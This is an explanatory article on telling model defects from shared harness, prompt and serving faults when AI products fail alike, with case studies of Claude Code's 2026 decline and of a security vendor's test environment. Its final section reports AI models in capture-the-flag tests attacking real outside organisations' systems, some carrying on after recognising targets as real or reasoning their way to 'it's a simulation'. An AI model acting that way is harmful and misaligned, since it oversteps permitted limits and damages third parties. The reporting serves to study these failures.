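# When AI products fail alike: telling a model defect from shared integration practices

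## Why identical failures do not by themselves point to the model

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which many companies build products, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models. Its deployers are the companies and people who put it to use, such as a bank with a customer chatbot, a law firm with a research tool, or a software company with a coding assistant. Instead of training a model, most deployers rent access to one over the internet or download one that its developer has released, then write or buy the software around it. Products from companies that have never dealt with each other can therefore contain the same model, and sometimes these products fail in the same way. For example, they may refuse the same harmless request, cite court cases that do not exist, or get worse in the same week.

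When products from several deployers use the same model and fail in the same way, the cause may be a defect in the model or a shared practice, meaning any choice about integration or oversight that recurs across deployers. A model defect is a reasonable first guess, since every product that contains the model also contains its faults. But deployers usually have more in common than the model. Many build with the same software libraries, copy the same example prompts, leave the same settings at their defaults and send the output on without reading it.

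### Independent companies and the same mistake

The strongest argument for blaming the model is that companies with separate staff, separate code and no contact are unlikely to all make the same mistake, whereas a single defect in the model would affect them all. In a hypothetical example, three companies build on model M. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of making a certain integration mistake, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that M has a defect with the same visible effect. If the companies err independently, the chance that all three make the mistake is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. The model defect is then a thousand times more likely, so anyone who sees all three products fail should blame M.

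The result of that calculation depends on the companies making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead there is an even chance that all three copied the relevant setting from the same published example, whose author also had a 1 in 100 chance of getting it wrong. The probability of a joint mistake is then about 1/2 × 1/100, or 1 in 200, which is five times the probability of the model defect. A joint mistake is now the more likely explanation, even though each company is as careful as before.

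The Knight–Leveson experiment tested this premise on people in 1986. Working from the same specification and without communicating, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program for a missile-launch decision. The experimenters ran the programs on a million random test cases and found that they failed on the same cases significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They had 23 models in five agent systems write the program in three programming languages, kept the 48 versions that passed a screening test, and counted the inputs on which at least two versions failed together. They found 429 such inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. They traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts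 of the specification that all the agents had used.

Deployers of a foundation model also work separately but from the same documents, such as the developer's quick-start guide, a library's sample code or the first tutorial in a search. The model may still be the cause of identical failures. Campos (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that a majority vote among three or five generated programs brought less than half the gain in reliability expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 30% of it when one model had written them all. A shared model does make failures coincide, but other shared sources do too.

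### The layers of a deployed product

When a customer asks a bank's chatbot what it costs to close an account early, for example, the question typically passes through several layers before an answer comes back, and a fault in any of them can look from the outside like a fault in the model.

Many products first search for documents related to the question and give them to the model to answer from. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or "retrieval" for short, and here it should fetch the bank's current list of fees. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an incident at a company where retrieval broke unnoticed. A scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model (a program that turns texts into numbers that are close together when their meanings are similar), while incoming questions still went through the old one. The average similarity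 between question and retrieved document fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned the usual number of documents, but most were now irrelevant. The model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained, and to that user the retrieval failure looked like a chatbot making things up.

The system prompt comes next. The deployer places these standing instructions before the user's text to set the tone, list subjects to avoid, and say what to do if the documents contain no answer. If the instructions require an answer every time, the model will give one even when the documents contain none.

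The harness is the program around the model that selects the model's input, carries out its actions and keeps its memory. (In practice it also runs the search and inserts the system prompt, so the order of these first layers is a simplification.) If the conversation grows long, the harness may cut the early part, including the customer's remark that the account is joint. Many deployers build their harness with an orchestration framework, a reusable software library for the purpose, and those who use the same framework share its rules for cutting long conversations.

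Serving infrastructure is the hardware and software that run the model and return its output. The model's developer, a cloud company or the deployer may operate it. It fails often enough that researchers study its failures. Paul and Nandy cite a 2025 analysis by Ranganathan and colleagues of 156 severe incidents in services that run AI models. Ranganathan and colleagues traced 60% of the incidents to the inference engine, the software that computes the model's output.

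The request then reaches the model layer, which has two parts. These are the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and a few settings that the deployer can change or leave at their defaults. One such setting is the temperature, which controls how randomly each next word is selected. Strictly, a model defect is a fault in the weights. If the temperature is too high for questions about fees, the fault lies with the deployer or with whoever chose the default.

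Human review, if there is any, comes last. A person reads the output before it takes effect and can stop a wrong fee the model has produced from reaching the customer. Products can share the practice of having no reviewer, just as they can share a copied prompt.

Different parties control these layers, and each sees little beyond its own. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), Neumann and Singh borrow an earlier comparison of AI supply chains to a blended soup. When a soup tastes wrong, it may be unclear which ingredient is to blame, and the problem may be the combination. They add that openly published model weights help an outside investigator less than one might hope, because the software around the model can stay closed.

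### A table with one full cell

A common cause is one factor that makes several products fail together. Both a model defect and a shared practice fit that definition, so showing that a common cause exists does not establish which of them it is. They are hard to tell apart because of confounding. A confounder is a factor that accompanies the suspected cause and also affects the outcome, so its effect can be mistaken for that of the suspected cause. For example, if M's developer publishes a prompt template and nearly every customer adopts it, anyone who compares M's customers with everybody else is comparing M with the template to other models without it.

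A two-by-two table can classify products by model (M or another model) and by practice (the shared practice F or no F). If a report that "everyone on M failed" comes only from deployers who follow F, it fills the cell (M, F) and leaves the other three empty.

The invented counts below illustrate what those three would contain. There are twelve hypothetical products, three in each cell, and each count is the number of products in that cell that fail.

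| What causes the failure | M, with F | M, no F | Other model, with F | Other model, no F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The practice alone | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Either one | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only both together | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every number in the first column is 1 because the observed failures are certain under each of the four explanations. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally probable under every explanation does not change the odds among them. That column alone therefore gives an analyst no reason to become more or less confident that the model is defective.

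The other columns distinguish the possible causes. If the model alone is at fault, the other three products on M also fail, however carefully they were built, and the six on other models work. If the practice alone is at fault, products that use F on other models also fail, while the three on M without F work. If either is enough to cause the failure, nine products fail and only those with neither work. If the failure requires both, only the original three fail. This last pattern is an interaction, the part of an outcome that comes from a particular pairing of model and practice and from neither alone. It leads to arguments that go nowhere, because people who blame M can cite working products that use F on another model, while people who defend M can cite working products on M without F.

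Real counts are less tidy, because a cause doesn't always produce its failure. Suppose that M is defective but the defect shows up in only half of the products that contain it. The chance that none of the three products with M but without F fails is then 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 8, and an analyst who saw a zero in that cell would wrongly conclude that M was not defective. The last column contains only zeros here, but failures among products with neither M nor F would point to a cause outside both, such as a question that any system would find hard. The ambiguous specification in the Knight–Leveson experiment was such a cause.

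Researchers can fill all four cells with a crossed test, which runs every model with every harness, but public records rarely fill them. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor take their cases from news articles, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes, and journalists write about products that fail. A product that runs on M without trouble is not an incident, so the cell that could show M is not at fault tends to stay empty. Developers and deployers have fuller data but little incentive to publish what they find. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still "nascent", and includes in it both the reconstruction of single events and the search for patterns across many.

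### Root causes and coupling factors

Nuclear engineers faced this problem much earlier. A power plant has spare pumps and valves, but a spare is useless if it fails along with the part it should replace. So when several units fail together, analysts look for both a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is why a given unit failed. The coupling factor is why several units shared the failure, and it can be a common design, a common maintenance procedure, or the same maintenance staff.

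The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its analysis on groups of components with a high potential to fail together. Its guideline NUREG/CR-5485 describes these components as usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance, environment and the like. The guideline's examples of coupling mechanisms are design, hardware, function, installation, maintenance and environmental conditions. The guideline concerns pumps and breakers, so the right-hand column below is an analogy.

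| Coupling mechanism | Counterpart among AI products |
|---|---|
| Design | The same retrieval design, prompt template or orchestration framework |
| Hardware | The same model; the same serving infrastructure |
| Function | The same task, such as answering legal questions |
| Installation | The same settings left at their defaults |
| Maintenance | The same routine, or lack of one, for updates, tests and human review |
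| Environmental conditions | The same kinds of user input, the same web pages, the same surge in traffic |

The model takes up half of one row, so an analyst who considers only the model leaves the rest of the table unexamined. The model's share of the table does not measure how often it is to blame.

Failures at real plants support the worry about the other rows. An NRC summary of common-cause failures lists maintenance practices as a major contributor. Similar events had occurred at different plants, where staff had lubricated circuit breakers too much, too little or too seldom, and had set switches wrongly on motor-operated valves. Someone who knew only that one type of breaker had failed at several sites could easily have blamed its manufacturer. Sometimes that would have been fair, since the NRC also names design problems as a significant contributor, many of them caused by design modifications.

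The coupling factor and the root cause can also differ within a single AI failure. Three deployers might each build a harness that expects answers in one exact format. M's developer then releases a version that formats answers slightly differently, still within what the documentation promised, and all three products break within the hour. The update is the coupling factor, because it explains why the products failed at once. The root cause is the rigid code in each harness. An analyst who goes by the timing alone would demand that the developer repair a model that has no defect.

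### Who must repair what, and who else is at risk

If the model alone is at fault, its developer has to fix it, and deployers can only work around the defect or switch models in the meantime. If the practice alone is at fault, switching models doesn't help. Each deployer has to change its own product, or the author of the template or library has to correct the original and get people to update. An interaction is the easiest case to fix, because repairing either the model or the practice is enough and the parties can choose the cheaper repair. The hardest case is when either factor alone is enough to cause the failure, because both may need repair. In the invented table, nine products fail for that reason, and fully repairing the model would fix only three of them, since the other six would still have F.

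The diagnosis also determines whom to warn. In the NRC's assessments of safety lapses, once inspectors find a deficiency in one component, analysts raise both the estimated failure probability of that component and the probability of a joint failure among similar components that the same deficiency could have affected. In the NRC's experience, the second adjustment is often a substantial part of the lapse's total significance. The equivalent for AI products is a list of everyone who shares the coupling factor, and the list depends on what that factor is. Suppose that F alone is to blame in the invented table but the warning goes to M's customers. It reaches six deployers, three of whom were never in danger, and misses the three who follow F on other models.

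### Are most AI failures system failures?

Some engineers argue that it is usually wrong to suspect the model first. In *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, Vardhan (2026) attributes most real-world failures to data pipelines, orchestration logic, infrastructure and operations. He appeals to post-incident analyses across the industry but names none and gives no figures. Pandruju (2026), a cloud architect at Amazon Web Services, likewise writes in *AI Doesn't Break Where You Think* that the model is not the problem in most cases, again without data. In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, Vinay (2025), a researcher at Microsoft, treats reliability as a system engineering problem and sets out fifteen failure modes, from incorrect tool calls to drift between versions. The list shows that such failures occur, but not what share of all failures they make up.

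Two studies do count failures. Paul and Nandy classified 150 incidents by where each failure began. Retrieval accounted for 25.3%, the model's generation of text for 20.7%, tools for 19.3%, orchestration for 18.7%, and connections between components for 16.0%. Nearly four in five therefore began outside the model's own output. Vardhan and Pandruju lack evidence of this kind, but the way the incidents were selected may have inflated that share. Of the 150, 97 came from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of open-source projects, chiefly frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, where people report faults in the framework. The study also admitted only systems with at least two interacting AI components, which excluded plain chatbots with a bad model. Classifying failures by origin also hides interactions. For example, 8% of all incidents were hallucinations under noisy context, in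 which the search supplies poor documents and the model answers from them anyway. Better retrieval would have prevented those failures, but quite possibly so would a model that declined to answer.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, examined 705 failures that users of the openly released DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen model families had reported on GitHub. They attributed 45.7% to the environment in which the model ran, such as clashing library versions, and 25.4% to users' configuration. Crashes made up 61.1% of the failures, but they are poor evidence about whether a model gives bad answers. The 239 cases in which the software ran but behaved wrongly are more relevant, and 139 of those (58%) still came from environment or configuration, according to the study's cross-tabulation.

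That is a majority, and the failures are of the relevant kind. Yet none of the study's main categories of cause covers bad behaviour that a model learned in training. The nearest is a class of 50 "core algorithm" defects, and more than half of these were bugs in the code that controls text generation. Someone who gets a confident but false date from a model may not think to report it on GitHub. The people in the sample also ran the model on their own machines, where they had far more chances to misconfigure it than a deployer who rents access.

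The study also found that the root causes were much the same in all three model families, although three unrelated companies had made the models. The mix of symptoms did differ. Llama's users reported four times as many crashes as cases of wrong behaviour, while DeepSeek's reported about as many of each. Yu and colleagues conclude that the trouble lies in the ecosystem the families share. This finding matters more for the table of four cells than the percentages do, because it gives evidence about other models under the same practice, the cell that a report of "everyone on M failed" leaves empty. For these failures, that evidence counts against the model being the cause.

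There may be no single answer to whether "most" failures belong to the system. Vardhan defines reliability as model quality multiplied by system integrity. With invented scores of 0.8 for the model and 0.5 for the system, reliability is 0.4. Perfecting the system alone would add 0.4, and perfecting the model alone would add 0.1. Perfecting both would add 0.6, which is 0.1 more than the sum of the separate gains. That extra 0.1 comes from the interaction between the two, so a tally that assigns each failure to either the model or the system cannot account for it.

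## Three Anthropic products that declined together in 2026

From March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for reading, writing and running code on a developer's machine, complained that the Claude models had become worse. The Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit developers use to build their own agents, and Cowork, an agent for office work, declined in the same period. On April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness, the software around the models. A model defect had been the obvious explanation because all three products run on the same models, but Anthropic could examine every layer because it makes both the products and the models.

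### Evidence that seemed to implicate the model

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, who published an analysis of Claude Code logs on April 2. It covered 6,852 sessions, with 17,871 blocks of the model's written reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a command), according to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?*. Laurenzo estimated that the model had reasoned much less since February. It also read less code before changing it, with the average number of reads before an edit falling from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times, citing The Register. An automatic check for stopping early, disclaiming responsibility or asking needless permission found no cases before March 8, then about ten a day through the end of the month.

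Laurenzo described the work as very consistent throughout, so the logs are good evidence that something changed. They can't show what changed, because every session ran the model and the harness together. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that Laurenzo linked the decline to a setting dated February 12 that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that the setting affected only the display. He added that because the stored logs no longer contained the reasoning, someone analyzing them could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. That objection weakens the estimate of how much the model reasoned, but not the counts of code reads and early stops, which don't depend on seeing the reasoning.

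On April 12 the company BridgeMind announced new results from its hallucination benchmark. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time, had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and from second place to tenth. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first run had six tasks and the second had thirty. VentureBeat reports that on the six tasks in both runs, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that difference seemed to come from a single answer. The result is therefore very weak evidence of any decline, let alone one in the model itself.

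Other measurements were no more specific. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites the head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. She also cites the firm Veracode, whose test gives no sign of a recent decline. The new Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% and 50% for two older Claude models.

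### Three changes in the harness

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the following dates and models. The last column states which sessions were at risk.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models | Sessions at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those on the default setting |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those resumed after more than an hour idle |
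| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those with the new prompt |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. *What is reasoning* explains that in some openly released models the setting is a line in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low", which the model has learned in training to follow. Claude Code sends the setting to the model with each request. Anthropic had set the default to high in February, but the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the product appeared frozen. On most tasks in Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster, so Anthropic made medium the default. It added several notices telling users they could switch back, but most stayed on medium. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

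The second change affected how much of its earlier reasoning the model received. A harness normally sends the conversation so far with each request, including the reasoning behind earlier edits. To avoid reprocessing it each time, Anthropic's servers keep recently processed conversations in a temporary store called a cache. If a session had been idle for over an hour, its conversation would have left the cache and the servers would have to process it again. Anthropic therefore decided to delete the old reasoning once at that point to reduce the processing.

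After a session had been idle, a bug made the harness keep deleting the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn. The model kept only its most recent block of reasoning and carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of a task, the model lost its reasoning for that task too. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also made later requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their usage allowances unusually fast. Idle sessions are common among heavy users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the developer Willison (2026) counted eleven open on his machine and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

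The third change came with Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Together with other changes to the prompt, this line made the model's code worse.

### Why they looked like a general decline

A user who had raised the effort setting and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until April 16. A user who kept the default and returned to the same session every morning would have had two faults at once from March 26. Different users might therefore have reported shallow work, a model that forgot things, or no problem at all. The model was the most visible thing they had in common, so a gradual decline in the model seemed to explain all these reports.

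Anthropic was slow to find the causes, partly because early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones. In 2023, users had also accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, and OpenAI had denied any significant change to its models after release.

Each change got through internal testing for a different reason. Tests of medium effort showed a small loss, which Anthropic judged acceptable. The deletion bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of software test because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more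 than a week to find and confirm the cause. The length limits went through several weeks of internal testing without lowering scores on any evaluation Anthropic ran at the time.

Many of Anthropic's own staff also used a different version of Claude Code. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026), one developer's April 1 reading of the accidentally leaked source code, describes a staff version that already contained the limits of 25 and 100 words. That version also had a second agent that tried to break any substantial piece of work before the first agent could report it as finished. If the length limits made the code worse, the second agent could have caught some of the damage before staff saw it. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this explanation, but it has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

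### What separated the causes

Anthropic cleared the model mainly because its API had not declined. Other companies' software uses the API to send requests to the model without Claude Code's harness. Testing the same inputs through the API is therefore a bare-model control, and it fills the two-by-two table's cell for products on M without F. If the model's weights had deteriorated, API users should have been affected too. Anthropic says it could confirm "immediately" that the API and the software that runs the model were unaffected, but it published no test results.

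Such a comparison also needs matching settings. Reasoning effort is set for each request, so an API request at medium effort should get the same shallower reasoning that Claude Code users got. An analyst who ran the API at high effort and Claude Code on its default would see a difference, and could correctly rule out the weights as the cause. But the analyst might then look for a bug in the harness, when the difference came from the effort setting.

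Anthropic tested the length limits more directly by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running its evaluations on each version, a method called ablation. The model and the rest of the prompt stay fixed, so a difference in the score should come from the missing line. Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations than before, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Neither a fault specific to Opus 4.7 nor a mismatch between the line and Opus 4.6, for which it wasn't written, would explain a drop in both. Chance is also a less likely explanation when the drop appears in two models. Still, Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how much their scores normally vary, and with enough evaluations, some would show a 3% drop by chance.

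Removing lines one at a time can also mislead when the lines interact. Suppose lines A and B are harmless alone but together lower the score by three points. Removing either one restores all three points. An analyst who added the two results would count six points of damage instead of three, and one who tested only A would attribute the whole loss to it. Anthropic said the limits did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", which leaves this possibility open.

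Each reversal gave a further comparison, because the product should recover once the harness is repaired even though the model stays the same. The April 20 reversal is especially useful because Anthropic changed the prompt back while keeping the same model. It had released Opus 4.7 and the new prompt together on April 16, so comparing the days before and after that date meant comparing two models as well as two prompts. The reversal of the effort setting on April 7 is harder to interpret because the deletion bug continued for three more days. Anthropic reports that it had resolved all three problems by April 20, but it gives no scores from before and after each repair, so recovery is the weakest of its three kinds of evidence.

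### When the servers are at fault

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had investigated a similar wave of complaints and found the causes elsewhere. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in its serving infrastructure:

- From August 5, 2025, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load.
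- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave high probability to words that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the answer, or obvious syntax errors in the code.
- New code, also deployed in late August, triggered a bug in the compiler that translates programs for Google's TPU chips. When a model generates text, it gives each possible next word a probability, and the server then picks one of the likelier words. Because of the bug, the server sometimes discarded the most probable word. Anthropic confirmed this for Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for two other models.

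These faults were in the shared serving system, so they could affect anyone whose requests passed through the same servers. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Retraining the model would not have helped, because the faults were not in the trained weights. Deployers had done nothing wrong and could not make the repair. The faults therefore belong to a third kind of common cause, separate from model defects and shared integration practices.

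A bare-model control would not have revealed such a fault, because a test through Anthropic's API uses the same servers as the product. An analyst whose test request reached a faulty server would see the plain model fail and wrongly blame the weights, while one whose request reached a healthy server would see it pass and wrongly blame the harness. The second error was quite likely at first, when 0.8% of requests went astray, because the chance that a hundred independent requests would all reach the right servers was 0.992 to the power of 100, or about 45%. Anthropic's routing also tended to keep a user on the same server, so repeated tests from one account would often have given the same result.

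Comparing the same model across different servers would have been more informative. Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and two of the three faults did not affect those platforms. The routing fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The weights were the same throughout, so differences that large would have pointed to the servers. In the 2026 case, Anthropic's statement that its servers were unaffected therefore matters as much as its statement about the API, and outsiders cannot check it directly.

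### Doubts about Anthropic's account

The three products that declined in 2026 count as one case, because changes Anthropic made to its own harness affected them all. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes a statement from Anthropic's developer account that the faults lay in the harness of Claude Code and the Agent SDK, and that Cowork suffered because it runs on the SDK. The case proves that a harness can produce what looks like a decline of the model, but it can't establish how often separate companies cause the same problem in their own products.

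The account also comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in clearing a model that it sells to many other companies. Some users suspected that the real reason for the changes was a shortage of computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied this was why it lowered the effort setting, and Anthropic has said that it never intentionally degrades its models. Anthropic's motive matters for trust but has little bearing on the diagnosis, because a default lowered to save computing power would still be a setting in the harness.

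Whether the April postmortem's list of causes is complete matters more. Laurenzo's analysis estimated that the model's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes. Hidden reasoning may explain part of that figure. But bcherny also named a real change from February 9, when Claude Code began using "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason, with Opus 4.6. After reading five transcripts from a dissatisfied user, he reported that every request had used high effort. He said the model had not reasoned at all in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested temporarily switching adaptive thinking off. If he was right, the errors came from an interaction between the model, which judged badly when to reason, and the harness, which left that judgment to the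 model. The postmortem does not list this interaction among the causes.

In *Is Opus 4.6 broken?*, a user of Cursor, another company's code editor, also complained of buggy code and unfinished plans from the same model. Cursor's default effort was high, and changes to Claude Code's harness should not have affected it. One user's impression is weak evidence, especially when complaints about Claude were widespread online, but it belongs in the cell for M without F, where we would expect no failures if the harness were the cause.

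Outsiders could check some of the account. The system prompt ships inside the Claude Code package, and *Claude Code system prompts* publishes the text extracted from new versions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one user still found instructions to be brief after Anthropic had removed the length limits. This need not contradict Anthropic, since on April 1 the published prompt already included an instruction to answer concisely. Readers can also compare dates with the official changelog. According to VentureBeat, the changelog's April 7 entry records that high effort was restored for business customers and those who pay through the API or a cloud platform, but does not mention individual subscribers. Anthropic's postmortem gives the same date without limiting the change to those customers.

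Independent trackers could show whether the product was getting worse, but not why. MarginLab's tracker, started in response to Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, runs programming tasks through the latest version of Claude Code every day, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. Each run tests the model, the harness and the servers together. Brown's own tracker, described in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, had the same limitation. It later showed Claude Code falling from about 65% of tasks solved to about 52%. Brown, who sells access to AI models, suggested that the cause might be a compressed version of the model, a change in routing or heavy load. He did not mention the harness, although Anthropic had found all three causes of an earlier decline there that spring. Running the same tasks through the API each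 day, at the same effort setting, would have helped test whether the harness was responsible.

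## Four laboratories' models in one supplier's test environment

Anthropic's three products shared their models as well as their harness. In a series of break-ins during security tests in 2026, the models came from four developers but shared a test environment.

Irregular is a security firm that AI developers hire to test their models before release. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to attack a fictional company on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Developers switch off the filters that normally block such activity, because they want to know what the model could do for an attacker. Some of Irregular's test machines had a live internet connection, although the models were told in their instructions that there was none. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used this connection to break into the real systems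 of outside organisations.

### Five disclosures in seven weeks

The search for these cases began after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident on July 21, in which several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own test records and published its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The other developers followed one at a time. The entries for Meta and Google below come from two press reports, Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) and Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

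| Date (2026) | Developer | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Anthropic | Three models had entered the systems of three organisations |
| August 4 | OpenAI | A model had broken into a real website whose name matched the fictional target |
| Week of August 3 | Meta | A model had broken into an outside service |
| September 9 | Anthropic | A fourth incident had occurred in January |
| September 18 | Google | Gemini had broken into three company systems in May |

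At the time, the incidents looked like a run of separate accidents. On August 5 the developer Willison (2026) introduced OpenAI's disclosure with "And another one" and said he had created a tag to keep track of them all. Because four laboratories were affected, it was natural to conclude that the newest models in general are able and inclined to attack real targets.

But the four cases were not independent. Constantin reports that, after Google's confirmation, Irregular said the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue and that Irregular had told the developers in late July. Constantin therefore treats the case as a supplier-management problem. On this reading, one firm had a faulty test environment, and any developer that sent the firm a capable model was at risk.

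The separate announcements had obscured this because each developer could examine only its own runs and wrote mainly about its own models. Still, Anthropic named Irregular on July 30, and OpenAI (2026) mentioned on August 4 that other laboratories had had related incidents in the same environment. Only Irregular could know how many of its customers the fault had affected. On August 7 Martin reported that the firm would not say whether it had affected any customers besides the three already known, and Google's case did not become public for another six weeks.

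Adding up the announcements can also count the same victim more than once. Irregular says that models from several customers attacked the same real website. When Anthropic examined its own break-in there, it found traces that it suspects other AI agents left.

### More than one fault in the "one issue"

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario. The firm had invented a company name for the scenario without noticing that the name matched a real internet domain. Some models failed to find what they needed on the simulated network, came across the real site and attacked it.

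The matching name explains why models from different developers attacked the same site, but it doesn't explain every incident. Anthropic says that its first three incidents each arose in a different scenario, and that the fourth came from another challenge in the same environment. The open connection is common to them all. The January incident used the same way out as a later one, so the connection had been open for months.

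The shared practice combined an open internet connection with instructions from Anthropic that said there was no access and set no limits on where a model could search for the flag. The open connection was not simply one party's mistake. Irregular says that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and Anthropic blames the mismatch on a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic adds that the models might have behaved differently had the instructions told them about the connection.

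### Why the open connection did not settle the outcome

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. That review missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

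If an open connection were enough to cause a break-in, there should have been far more break-ins. But the other 141,000 runs can't all be counted as cases in which a model saw a real target and left it alone, because Anthropic does not report how many had a working connection, and a model that can finish its task on the simulated network has little reason to look beyond it.

In three of the four incidents, something had gone wrong with the intended task. Claude Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions against the right target without finding the flag. An unreleased research model lost its target when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to quit eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with instructions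 that let it end an impossible task without penalty, and the model quit every time within four turns of losing its target. So the environment contributed both an open connection and, for some models, the lack of a way to stop.

The models responded differently to signs that the systems were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, wrote early in its run that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, and 15 outside systems ran the harmful code it released. The research model realised late in its run that it had entered a real company's systems, and stopped.

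In July, Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that newer models behave better. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to an operational failure and two alignment problems. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now described their actions as reckless and their reasoning as biased, in that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

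Part of the evidence came from replaying the runs. When Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had originally stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Its original stop, the one encouraging result in the July account, had therefore been mostly luck. For the same reason, a single run of each model is a poor basis for ranking them.

Anthropic also edited the transcripts to see what would change a model's behaviour:

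- Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company in 69% of unedited replays. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference (67%), but a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero.
- At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence of a real system made it much more likely to write that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. It still acted in about 45% of them, much as before. It abandoned the original plan only when a message stated unambiguously that the system was on the public internet.

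Clearer instructions would probably have prevented the attack in Opus 4.7's case. Moderately strong evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did, which is harder to attribute to the test environment.

In a further test, Anthropic gave eight of its models simulated tasks that they could solve only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its runs, compared with 12% to 39% for the other seven. The program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, so those percentages are probably higher than an ordinary test would produce. The gap between models is more informative, although it isn't evidence about models from OpenAI, Meta or Google.

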